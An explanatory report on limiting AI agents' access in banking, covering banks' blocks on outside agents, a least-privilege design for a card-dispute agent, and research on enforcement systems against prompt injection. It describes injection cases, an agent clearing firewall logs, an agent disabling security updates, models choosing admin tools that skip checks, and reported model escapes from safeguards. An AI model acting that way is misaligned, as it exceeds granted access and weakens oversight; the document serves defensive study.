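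Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, said on October 13 that the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The head of the broker Charles Schwab described similar blocks the next day. Citigroup and Bank of America had restrictions in place by October 19 (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported on October 22 that Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking agents.

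One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had accessed the account without permission. This would be expected with password logins, since the bank receives the same password either way. A delegated token would identify the agent and the customer who authorized it.

The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is thin. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the reported detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". But the argument for blocking password logins doesn't depend on these reports, because an untested agent with a customer's password is a risk even if it has done nothing wrong.

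The banks also had money at stake. Albu reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo warned that AI assistants could move idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, while the average US checking account pays 0.1%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year. Wells Fargo's chief executive called the worry greatly exaggerated, since customers can already move their money online. Still, a bank worried about losing deposits might be slower to build a safe way for agents to move money than a bank worried only about security.

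So far the banks have mostly offered read-only access. Citigroup lets customers authorize limited, read-only access through providers it has approved, according to Sunil (2026), in *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*. Schwab plans to let outside models fetch balances and investment research through an MCP server but not transfer money, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese news report on the restrictions. Under the intersection rule, a transfer through the agent would fail because the customer has permission to make it but the agent does not.

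Letting agents pay would require better proof of who they are and what they may do. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards group, told Daly that blocking agents is right until they have verifiable credentials. The alliance is working on digital identities that would let an agent show that a verified person had authorized it to do specific things within set limits. The United States has no national scheme for this. Some states issue digital driver's licenses, but Shikiar says most people don't know what to do with them.

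No federal law fully settles who pays when an agent loses a customer's money, as 财联社 points out. Banks have started to settle it by contract. Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). Beliūnas wrote in October, in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (2026), that the bank would treat an agent's actions as the customer's own from November 24. The bank's records already do this, since a password login records the customer's name and nothing about the agent. Regulators privately welcomed banks' blocks on agents, Albu reports, but officials think the law may need clarifying. Meanwhile, a customer who claims that an agent broke its instructions will struggle to prove it from the bank's log.

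## How should a security team decide what an AI tool may read and do?

Companies seldom have a list of the access each task needs, so a security team has to write one before it can limit an AI tool to that access.

Suppose a bank receives about 10,000 disputes a month over card charges and wants an AI agent to handle them. The security team has to turn "handle disputes" into permissions that software can check.

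### From a task to a set of permissions

The team starts by writing down the task in specific terms, such as "For a dispute that a customer has already opened, compare the charge with the customer's recent transactions, draft a reply, and credit the customer if the charge is small and the bank's rules allow it." A description like "Handle disputes" is too loose, because it could cover anything from writing to a shop to closing an account.

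At this stage, the team can also ask whether the task needs an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with security agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, suggests that companies also consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process. If the bank always refunds disputes under $10, a few lines of ordinary code could pay them without an AI model.

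Next, the team lists the systems and records that the task needs. Past cases are the best guide, as long as the team asks which records employees used to reach a decision. Employees may also open records they don't need, such as a customer's mortgage, out of habit. The team should also mark any text that outsiders write, such as the customer's letter or a merchant's receipt, because it can contain a prompt injection.

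The team then classifies the agent's possible actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, as the agencies recommend. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that coordinates financial regulators), proposes similar criteria. Depending on the risk, the bank would prohibit some actions, require approval from one or two people for others, and put extra controls on the rest.

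Sorting actions rather than systems helps, since the same payment system handles a $20 credit and a $20,000 one. Whether an action can be undone can matter more than its size. A bank can usually take back a mistaken $150 credit, but it can't take back a letter that contains another customer's transactions.

The team starts the tool with no access and adds a permission only when a test case fails without it. Trimming broad access later rarely works, because unnecessary permissions go unnoticed.

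Each permission also needs limits on amount, rate and duration, which the team can work out from normal business. Suppose the agent handles about 333 disputes a day, 40% end in a credit, and the average credit is $120. It would then issue about 133 credits a day, worth $16,000. A cap of $25,000 a day leaves room for busy days. A cap of $70,000 would do nothing, because even a $200 credit on every dispute would cost only about $67,000. The agent handles about 14 cases an hour on an ordinary day, so a rate limit of 50 an hour would rarely slow it down.

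The agent's access to a customer's records should end when the case closes. This works only if the bank's systems check permissions at each request. The agencies describe a scenario in which a customer support agent keeps relying on a stored approval after an attacker has compromised one of its components.

The tool also needs a named owner. JPMorgan Chase's letter recommends identifiable human ownership of the system, its approved use and its controls. For the dispute agent, the head of the disputes department is probably a better choice than the developer, who has an interest in making the agent more capable. If the owner leaves, the agent's access should lapse until someone else accepts ownership.

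Finally, the team keeps removing access that the agent doesn't use. The agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker later compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's permission to change contracts and approve payments.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's access can also grow without anyone changing its code. Someone may connect a new tool, or the company that runs an existing tool may change what it does. Either change should require a new approval.

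Usage logs make it easy to find permissions that the agent never uses. They are less helpful for finding permissions that it uses unnecessarily, since an agent that opens the mortgage file in every case will appear to need it. JPMorgan Chase lists opening customer records more broadly than the task requires as a sign of scope creep.

### Five levels of least privilege

A list of systems an AI tool may access is too coarse to define its permissions. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on how companies authorize AI agents, apply least privilege at five levels.

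The broadest level is the inventory, the set of tools shown to the model. The dispute agent would have tools for reading the case, reading transactions, drafting a letter and issuing a credit, but none for changing an address. Hiding a tool doesn't block it, so the agent's credential must also lack the right to change addresses.

The invocation level concerns whether the current step needs a given tool. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that calculates a total and then emails it. During the calculation, the agent should have access to the calculator but not to email, so an injected instruction can't trigger a message at that point. Likewise, the dispute agent doesn't need the credit tool while it is reading the customer's letter. The paper also suggests a fixed role as an outer limit on what an agent may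 ever do.

The team should next limit the arguments, the details the model fills in when it calls a tool. A credit should go only to the account in the case, and it should not exceed $200 or the amount in dispute. Better still, the bank's software can take the account number from the case record, so the model never supplies it. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, an agent books a flight to Tokyo. Its $847 payment has to be within a $1,500 limit and also be for the right destination and date.

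The data level concerns how much information a tool returns. A request for transactions could return the date, merchant and amount of each one without the card number, so the agent never receives that number and can't leak it.

The last level is delegation, or what a sub-agent inherits. A sub-agent that only reads merchants' receipts shouldn't inherit the ability to issue credits.

For the dispute agent, limits on the credit tool's arguments probably reduce risk the most. The agent can't do its job without the tool, and nearly all the financial risk lies in the amount and recipient of each credit.

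### The dispute agent's permissions

With these levels in mind, the invented bank might settle on the following permissions:

| Action | Allowed? | Limit or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the dispute and the documents attached to it | Yes | Only for the case in hand, while it is open |
| Read the customer's transactions | Yes | Last 90 days, while the case is open; no card numbers |
| Draft a letter | Yes | An employee checks and sends it |
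| Issue a credit | Yes | Up to $200 per case, and $25,000 a day across all cases |
| Issue a larger credit | No | The agent can recommend one to an employee |
| Open or reopen a case | No | An open case unlocks a customer's records |
| Change contact details or close an account | No | The task doesn't need it |
| Read keys, edit logs or change permissions | No | These would let the agent escape the other limits |
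| Work on more than 50 cases an hour | No | Normal volume is about 14 |

The ban on opening cases is easy to overlook, but the bank ties the agent's read access to open cases, so an agent that could open them could read any customer's transactions. A team could also overlook that the $200 limit has to apply to the whole case. An agent limited to $200 per call could make five calls and pay out $1,000.

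Some experts would consider this table too permissive. Surapani and colleagues would have a person approve every payment, along with deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The six security agencies go further and advise companies to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Card transactions are sensitive even when the credits are small, so a bank that followed this advice strictly wouldn't use an agent for disputes at all. Banks don't seem to be that strict, since The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) reports that all the major US banks use agents, in areas that include payments and wealth management.

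### How much harm could it do?

Now suppose the bank had connected the agent through a service account that could read all two million customers and issue unlimited credits. The agent would handle ordinary disputes just as well, but its blast radius would be far larger. If disputes stay open for ten days on average, about 3,300 are open at any time, which gives this comparison:

| What could go wrong | Dispute agent | Broad service account |
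|---|---|---|
| Customers exposed if an injected instruction succeeds in one case | 1 | 2 million |
| Customers exposed if an attacker controls the whole agent | About 3,300 at a time | 2 million |
| Largest possible credit in one case | $200 | No limit |
| Most the agent could pay out in a day | $25,000 | No limit |

The difference matters for accidental errors as well as attacks. If the model drops a decimal point and turns a credit of $84.50 into $8,450, the bank's software rejects the request when it comes from the narrow agent but pays the credit when the request comes from the service account.

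The rate limit gives employees time to react. Without it, an agent that issued a $200 credit every two seconds would hit the daily cap in just over four minutes. At 50 cases an hour, it would take two and a half hours. With the service account, the same agent could pay out $360,000 in the first hour, even if it kept every credit to $200.

The narrow permissions still leave some risk. The daily cap resets each morning, so if nobody noticed a problem for 30 days, the bank could lose $750,000. Someone needs to get an alert well before the agent reaches the cap. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose, which would delay credits for genuine customers.

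Financial losses are easier to limit than data exposure, because the bank can set a cap on them. Exposing 3,300 customers' spending could cost the bank more than $25,000, and no cap would recover the data. The permissions also do little to stop the agent from wrongly rejecting disputes. An employee checks each letter before it goes out, but may not notice that the agent misread a transaction.

### Keys, logs and security settings

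An agent that can reach its own controls can get around every other limit in the table, whether through a mistake or an attack.

An agent that can read a key gains the access that key grants, as in the PocketOS deletion. The software around the model should therefore hold keys instead of the agent.

Logs need protection because investigators depend on them after something goes wrong. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates, with broad permission to change files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that deleting a log require a person's approval.

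Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping logs in storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. A full log contains a lot of customer data, so the agent shouldn't be able to read logs from other cases.

An agent that can change its own permissions could remove the other limits in the table. Agents can weaken security even without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible, which turns off security updates because they cause restarts. They recommend that agents never change their own privileges, and that the system's designers or operators decide which actions need human approval.

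### When reading becomes dangerous

An AI tool that can send data out can leak anything it reads, as EchoLeak showed. Yet security teams often grant read access freely because reading doesn't change anything.

Checking each permission separately won't catch the risks of combining them. Reading a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but doing one after the other can be a data breach. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. In their design, the software blocks the salary lookup because the task covers only the calendar, and blocks the email because the task doesn't include sending anything, so it doesn't have to recognize the invitation as an attack.

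It is harder to control what an agent can infer by combining information it may legitimately read. An assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts could work out relationships that none of these sources reveals alone. Surapani and colleagues found no existing method that prevents an agent from learning more in total than its task requires.

For now, a security team can check each pairing of source and exit route by hand. For every source the agent reads and every route by which data could leave, the team asks what the worst message would be. Ten sources and five routes make 50 pairs, which a team can check in an afternoon. Besides email, data can leave through a web request, a comment on a shared document or the description on a payment.

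The dispute agent has two such routes, the letter and the text next to a credit on the customer's statement. The bank can close the second route by using a fixed phrase for every credit. The letter is fairly safe because the agent can read only one customer's transactions at a time, so it can't include anyone else's. This limit protects customers more reliably than the employee's check, since an employee in a hurry might miss another customer's transaction.

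### One agent prepares, another approves

The bank might later propose speeding up credits above $200 by having one agent prepare them and a second agent approve them. This would formally satisfy separation of duties, because neither agent could complete a payment alone.

Separation of duties works for people partly because two employees are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud. Two agents that run on the same model may well make the same mistake, and an injected instruction that works on one could also work on the other. Suppose the first agent gets 1% of credits wrong and a second agent checks its work. If the second agent misses one error in ten, 0.1% of credits go out wrong. If it has most of the same weaknesses as the first and misses eight in ten, 0.8% do.

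Del Rosario and colleagues recommend that an automated checker use a different prompt, persona or model from the agent whose plan it checks. A different model seems the best option, since a new prompt leaves the underlying model's weaknesses in place. The checker should also gather its own evidence. If the plan concerns a disputed charge, for example, the checker should look up the charge itself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

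The agent that prepares credits must not have permission to approve them, and the agent that approves them must not have permission to create or edit them. Each approval should cover one exact amount and one account, so that any later change cancels it. The bank should also not let one employee control both agents' settings.

Larger sums need both a person's approval and a second agent's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, but want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. Ordinary software can often do part of the checking better than either agent. A program that compares the credit with the disputed charge will catch a wrong amount every time, and text in a receipt can't stop it from doing so.

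### What US banks have changed

Several large and mid-sized US banks have recently tightened controls on their own agents in response to the escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026). These agents are separate from the outside agents that banks have blocked from customer accounts.

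The report relies on unnamed sources, and some of the changes have more support than others:

- Four sources said that banks were limiting what their agents could access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity.
- Two said that banks were restricting agents' credentials and the systems they may use, and keeping test environments apart from daily operations.
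- One said that banks were limiting how long agents can keep working and keeping passwords and records out of their reach.

The News International, summarizing the Reuters report, adds that banks are limiting how much work an agent can do and studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials. They are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a faulty agent. A bank that relies on an agent to process loans can't simply turn it off, so banks are also testing backup processes. Kill switches may be far from standard, based on the survey reported in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

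Most of these are familiar security measures, which some banks already had and have only tested or extended. No bank had suffered an incident of this kind, so the changes are precautions, and there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

The News International describes banks as treating agents more like employees, with defined credentials and limits. In its July letter, JPMorgan Chase advised against thinking of agents as "synthetic employees" and preferred to focus on who is accountable for an agent's actions. The comparison with employees is useful when it leads a bank to give each agent its own account, but less useful for setting limits, because agents work much faster than employees.

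### Do tight limits make agents useless?

One objection to tight permissions is that they stop agents from handling the unplanned cases that companies buy them for. Every refusal creates work for an employee, and enough refusals would make the agent not worth having. One source told Reuters that the Hugging Face incident had made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models.

Tight limits can make a company less secure. Surapani and colleagues warn that developers will bypass the official process if it is harder than the alternative. They may connect an unregistered agent with a shared key, and the security team then has no control over it.

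The objection applies to some limits but not others. A ban on reading other customers' records doesn't hinder the dispute agent, because no dispute requires them. The 90-day limit does interfere with its work when a customer disputes a subscription that began a year ago. A security team can identify which limits cause problems by measuring false refusals, which are legitimate requests that the rules reject.

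Surapani and colleagues note that studies of agent security almost always leave out a measure of usefulness. Without one, a system that refuses everything gets a perfect score for stopping attacks. They recommend measuring security and usefulness together, on the same realistic tasks.

Before launch, the bank can run the agent on a few hundred old disputes, some with injected instructions, in a test copy of its systems. Employees decide in advance which actions each case needs. The team then counts how many necessary actions the rules block and how many harmful ones they allow.

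After launch, the team can review a random sample of refusals. Suppose the agent makes 60,000 requests in a month and the rules refuse 1,200. Employees check 200 refusals and find that 150, or 75%, were legitimate requests. That suggests the rules wrongly refused about 900 requests that month, or roughly 1.5% of all legitimate requests if every request they allowed was legitimate.

That percentage can understate the problem. If the 900 refusals fell in 700 different disputes, 7% of customers had to wait for an employee. The count will also miss some cases, because an agent that lacks a tool may give up without making a request, so the team should also count the disputes that the agent passes on unfinished.

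Suppose 600 of the 900 false refusals involve subscriptions older than 90 days. The bank could prevent most of the false refusals by letting the agent read up to a year of charges from the merchant in dispute, while keeping the 90-day limit for everything else. An attacker would gain very little from this change. It is a better solution than letting the agent read a full year of all transactions, which would expose far more data than the problem requires.

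The team should make such changes one at a time, give each an end date, and work out the new blast radius beforehand. For instance, raising the credit limit from $200 to $500 would multiply the largest possible error in a single case by 2.5. The bank's maximum daily loss would stay at $25,000 if the daily cap didn't change.

False refusals show only that wider access would be useful. Before raising the credit limit, the bank also needs to know how often the agent gets credits wrong. Its error rate on small credits may not hold for larger ones. If errors rise after a change, the team should reverse it. The agencies likewise recommend using continuous evaluation to expand or remove an agent's access.

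## How are limits enforced while the tool runs, and how well do they work?

A permission table has no effect until software checks each tool call against it. A simpler option is to give the model all its tools without that software and ask it to use the least powerful one that can complete the task.

### Can a model limit itself?

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models choose ordinary tools when more powerful ones are also available. They built 544 scenarios in eight fields, including healthcare, government and databases. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. Three are ordinary, and the other three use administrator rights, skip safety checks or otherwise go further than the task requires. AI models and then human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, because otherwise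 a more powerful tool might have been the sensible choice.

The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a message that the service is busy, and a second call works. The powerful tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, and its choice counts as over-privileged if it uses a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one.

In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enroll a student in a biology course. A small model, Qwen3-4B, tried an ordinary enrollment tool and got an error message with an instruction to retry. It then switched to an administrator tool that skips the enrollment checks. The student was enrolled, so a user who looked only at the result would have noticed nothing wrong.

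Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst was Qwen3-8B at 64.9%, and the best was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 2.6% (14 scenarios). GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the start in only five scenarios, but in another 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. A company that tests its agent only while all its systems are working could miss most of this behavior.

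Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that the scoring is partly lenient, because it ignores powerful tools used after every ordinary tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked. But few workplaces have systems that always fail on the first try, so the rates are probably higher than a company would see on a normal day.

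Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from making over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after such training. Both became much better at refusing harmful tasks, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other.

Telling models to use the fewest permissions and retry before escalating helped, but less once tools began to fail. Training them specifically to avoid the problem worked better. The researchers first showed models good examples, then rewarded them for finishing with ordinary tools and penalized them for using powerful ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its general abilities. The training scenarios were separate from the test scenarios but had the same design, so the improvement may be smaller in a real company's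 systems.

Parkinson and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels giving an irrelevant response time did not help. On most models, though, the agent mainly tried all the ordinary tools first, then used a powerful one anyway. Combining the labels with the instruction worked better, in the best case raising the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%.

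Labels and instructions are worth using because they take little effort, but they don't replace a credential that gives an agent access only to the tools it needs.

### One tool call, from proposal to log

An enforcement point sits between the model and the company's systems. For the invented bank's dispute agent, the rule for credits might look like this:

```
allow issue_credit(case, account, amount) when
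    case.status == "open"
    and account == case.account
    and amount > 0
    and amount <= case.disputed_amount
    and case.credited_so_far + amount <= 200
    and credited_today + amount <= 25000
otherwise refuse
```

Suppose a customer disputes a charge of $84.50, and the model proposes a credit for that amount. The software around the model sends the proposal to the enforcement point with the agent's token. The enforcement point checks that the token is valid and belongs to this agent, then looks up the account number and disputed amount in the bank's own records.

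If every condition holds, the enforcement point adds $84.50 to the running totals and forwards the call to the payment system. It has to check and update the totals in a single step, because otherwise two calls arriving at the same time could each pass the check but together exceed the limit. If the payment fails, the software subtracts the amount from the totals.

If the customer has already received $150 on this case, the new total would be $234.50, so the enforcement point refuses the call. It can then stop the agent, ask a person, or return an error with the reason. Returning an error lets the agent continue, perhaps by recommending the credit to an employee. In all three cases, the log records the proposed call, the rule that applied, the decision and the result.

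The enforcement point should also fail closed, meaning it refuses any call that no rule covers or that it can't check because a record is missing or the rule software has failed. The test system in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) works this way. It also ties one kind of token to a private key, so a thief who steals only the token can't use it.

The enforcement point decides whether to allow each call without using a model, so an injected instruction can't make it allow a call it would otherwise block. But it checks only the calls that pass through it, and an agent may have built-in tools, such as one for running code, that bypass it.

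Companies may have to add authorization checks for each tool call themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of several frameworks for building agents. The frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default they did not check whether each call was authorized.

### Rules for each call

Researchers have tested many enforcement designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark in which an agent does everyday tasks with simulated email, Slack, travel and banking tools. Some of the data it reads contains prompt injections. The benchmark measures how often the attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent completes. In the original results, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 47.7% of the time and reduced the share of tasks it completed from 69.0% to 50.1%.

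A security team can write rules by hand for a predictable job like handling disputes, but not for every request an office assistant might receive. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first rules allow only a search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the model proposes rules that allow reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that name.

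One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The injection might also persuade the rule-writing model to add such a rule. To prevent this, Progent compares each new set of rules with the old one. If *A(P)* is the set of all calls that rules *P* allow, Progent applies new rules *P′* automatically only when

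*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

If the new rules allow anything the old ones refused, the change is an expansion and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can be satisfied, compares the two sets of rules.

With GPT-4o as the agent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% succeeded with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks on both benchmarks as it did without Progent. These tests automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone, written before the agent had read any outside text, reduced attack success to 2.5%. Having a person review the rules and expansions reduced it to zero. Expansions made up 6% of rule changes.

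The AgentDojo test left out two attacks that steer the agent toward a different hotel, because the agent is allowed to book hotels. The test also allowed all non-sensitive tools that only read data, so it shows little about limiting what an agent reads.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a less favorable result for Progent. At least 20 of 629 AgentDojo attacks succeeded (more than 3%), and the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested Progent with hand-written rules and recorded no successful attacks. Under attack, the agent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of workspace tasks. Hand-written rules look like the better choice for a narrow job such as disputes.

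### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Progent still lets the model that plans the work read the attacker's email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes and builds on CaMeL, a 2025 design that divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails and documents and extracts values from them, but it can't send instructions back to the first. Ordinary software runs the program and makes the tool calls.

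Separating the models doesn't prevent every attack. Suppose the program sends a report to the address in Bob's latest email. An attacker who can alter that email can't add a step to the program but can change the address. CaMeL therefore tags each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks the tags before each tool call. A company could allow confidential reports to be sent only to addresses from its staff directory.

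In SecureClaw's comparison, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The comparison used a rival's adaptation of CaMeL, which may not perform as well as the original. Some loss of function still seems inherent in the design, because the first model has to write the program before any model has read the data. If a user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, the first model has very little to plan with.

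Writing the program in advance also requires knowing the format of each tool's results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add this information to every tool description, which it describes as a modest, one-time job. The running cost is a bigger concern. For the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

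### Permissions worked out from the task

A typical OAuth permission lets an agent make transfers but doesn't limit the amount or the recipient. A $500 cap helps, but the agent could still pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, a system that derives the exact calls allowed from the user's request.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi balance to Citi from their Chase account. PAuth would work as follows:

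1. Each bank's server receives the signed request. A language model on the server translates it into code, and ordinary software works out which calls that server should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, for the Citi balance divided by four.
2. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed record that also shows how it produced the figure.
3. The agent passes the record to Chase and requests a $100 transfer. Chase checks Citi's signature, does the division and makes the transfer.

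If the agent requests $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the customer for permission.

The researchers tested 100 tasks and 634 unauthorized calls, such as payments of the wrong amount or purchases that skipped a budget check. They made these calls directly instead of trying to trick an agent into making them. PAuth stopped all 634. It let all 100 tasks through when the request included every detail. With the original wording, it let 71 through, and the other 29 led to a question for the user. Translating each task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 for each server involved.

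Every server also needs the new software and a language model, and each one receives the full text of the task. If a customer asked an agent to buy medicine and pay for it, the bank would learn what the medicine was. PAuth would be easier to introduce inside one company, because the company controls all the servers and may already have the right to see the data.

A system called MiniScope works with existing permissions instead. It identifies which OAuth permissions include others, assigns each a weight and chooses the set with the lowest total weight that covers the task, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). However, there may be no single smallest set. For example, an agent that needs one letter from a lawyer could have permission to read everything in one folder, or to read that lawyer's letters in every folder. Neither permission includes the other, so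 the choice depends on the weights the company assigns.

### Hiding tools until they are needed

Another approach is to control which tools the model can see. AgenTRIM restricts the list of visible tools at each step. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes risk-aware causal gating, which shows a risky tool only when the task needs it and a trusted source has authorized it. For example, an agent replying to an email can't see the sending tool until software has confirmed the recipient.

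The system chooses a route to the goal by giving each route a score and taking the lowest:

*score = number of steps + λ × total risk*

A tool that only reads has a risk of 0, one that makes reversible changes has a risk of 1, and one that sends, deletes or pays has a risk of 4. The company sets λ according to how cautious it wants to be. With λ at 2, a tool with a risk of 4 adds 8 to the score, so the system chooses a safe route even if it is seven steps longer.

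Iyer and Babu tested seven models against 240 injection attempts each. An earlier method showed the models only the tools needed for the next step but ignored risk, and every model made the attacker's high-risk call 25% of the time. With risk-aware gating, no model made that call. The agents still completed every task that needed a risky tool, and used about 17% more tokens on average.

A quarter of the scenarios contained a risky shortcut that the earlier method showed to the model and the new method did not. The results were identical across models because no model can call a tool that the software has removed, so the test mainly confirms that the software works. The result also depends on the authorization being genuine, and the defense fails if text in an email can mark the email's sender as a confirmed recipient.

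### Finer permissions and a price on access

An agent that needs to see one day of a calendar often gets access to the whole calendar. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) arranges each application's data in a tree, so that a calendar permission can cover a year, a month or a single day. Suppose an agent has permission to read October 1 to 10 and asks for October 1 to 15. The software subtracts the permitted dates from the requested ones and refuses the request because October 11 to 15 remain.

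AC4A applies the same permissions to web pages, where an agent would normally see everything on the screen. Sharma and Grossman demonstrate it with a game and a flight booking but don't measure how well it resists attacks. AC4A depends on each application correctly matching its functions and page elements to the tree. Information can also leak between branches. For example, if a meeting this week is marked "weekly", the agent can guess that there is one next week.

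*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it borrow more for a limited time, up to a maximum set by its owner. Borrowed access uses up a budget that refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each option would use, so it can choose one that uses less or return access it no longer needs.

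Access becomes more expensive as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as Willison's combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. If φ is the share of the combination that the agent would have, the price is multiplied by

*1 / (1 − φ)*

This gives 1.5 for one of the three parts and 3 for two. Software outside the model always refuses the third part. If the agent has read private data, that still counts after it gives up access, because the data remains in the text the model works from.

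This proposal has no test results. The closest evidence is the experiment with labels, in which models responded to information about privilege but often used powerful tools anyway. The budget and the ban on certain combinations would probably matter more than the prices.

### Comparing the results

The main measured results are:

| Design and test | Attacks or unauthorized calls that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Cost |
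|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | About as many as before | Extra model use to write rules; approval for 6% of changes |
| Progent, Agent Security Bench | 70.3% before, 3.9% after | About as many as before | Extra model use to write rules |
| CaMeL, AgentDojo (SecureClaw's run) | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 | Nearly three times the tokens, in a separate test |
| PAuth, its own benchmark | 0 of 634 | 100 of 100 with full details; 71 of 100 as first worded | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server |
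| Risk-aware causal gating, its own benchmark | 25% before, 0% after | All those needing a risky tool | About 17% more tokens |

These figures don't show which design is best, because the tests used different models, tasks and attacks. Most also come from a system's own developers, who choose tests that suit their design.

The attack success rates measured before each defense was added are also becoming outdated, because newer models resist the standard attacks better. In the banking tests in *aiAuthZ* (2026), none of the 20 attacks on each of two undefended 2026 models succeeded. But new attacks can still work. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro. A filter called PIGuard reduced this to zero, but newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

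A benchmark can also count harmless behavior as a successful attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that booked the right hotel but quoted reviews in which an attacker had recommended a different hotel. The AgentDojo benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the other hotel's name appeared in the answer.

Injected text can't change a fixed rule, and for a bank or hospital that is a stronger reason to use an enforcement point than these percentages. The benchmarks are more useful for checking whether a model writes good rules and how much work the rules block.

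### What remains unsolved

Designs that derive permissions from a request work less well when the request is vague. A user who tells an agent to "sort out my bills" hasn't specified any payment, so a model has to infer which ones to allow, possibly after reading a bill that an attacker wrote. Vague requests also make agents easier to attack. In AutoDojo's banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time on the most open-ended requests and 13.9% on fully specified ones.

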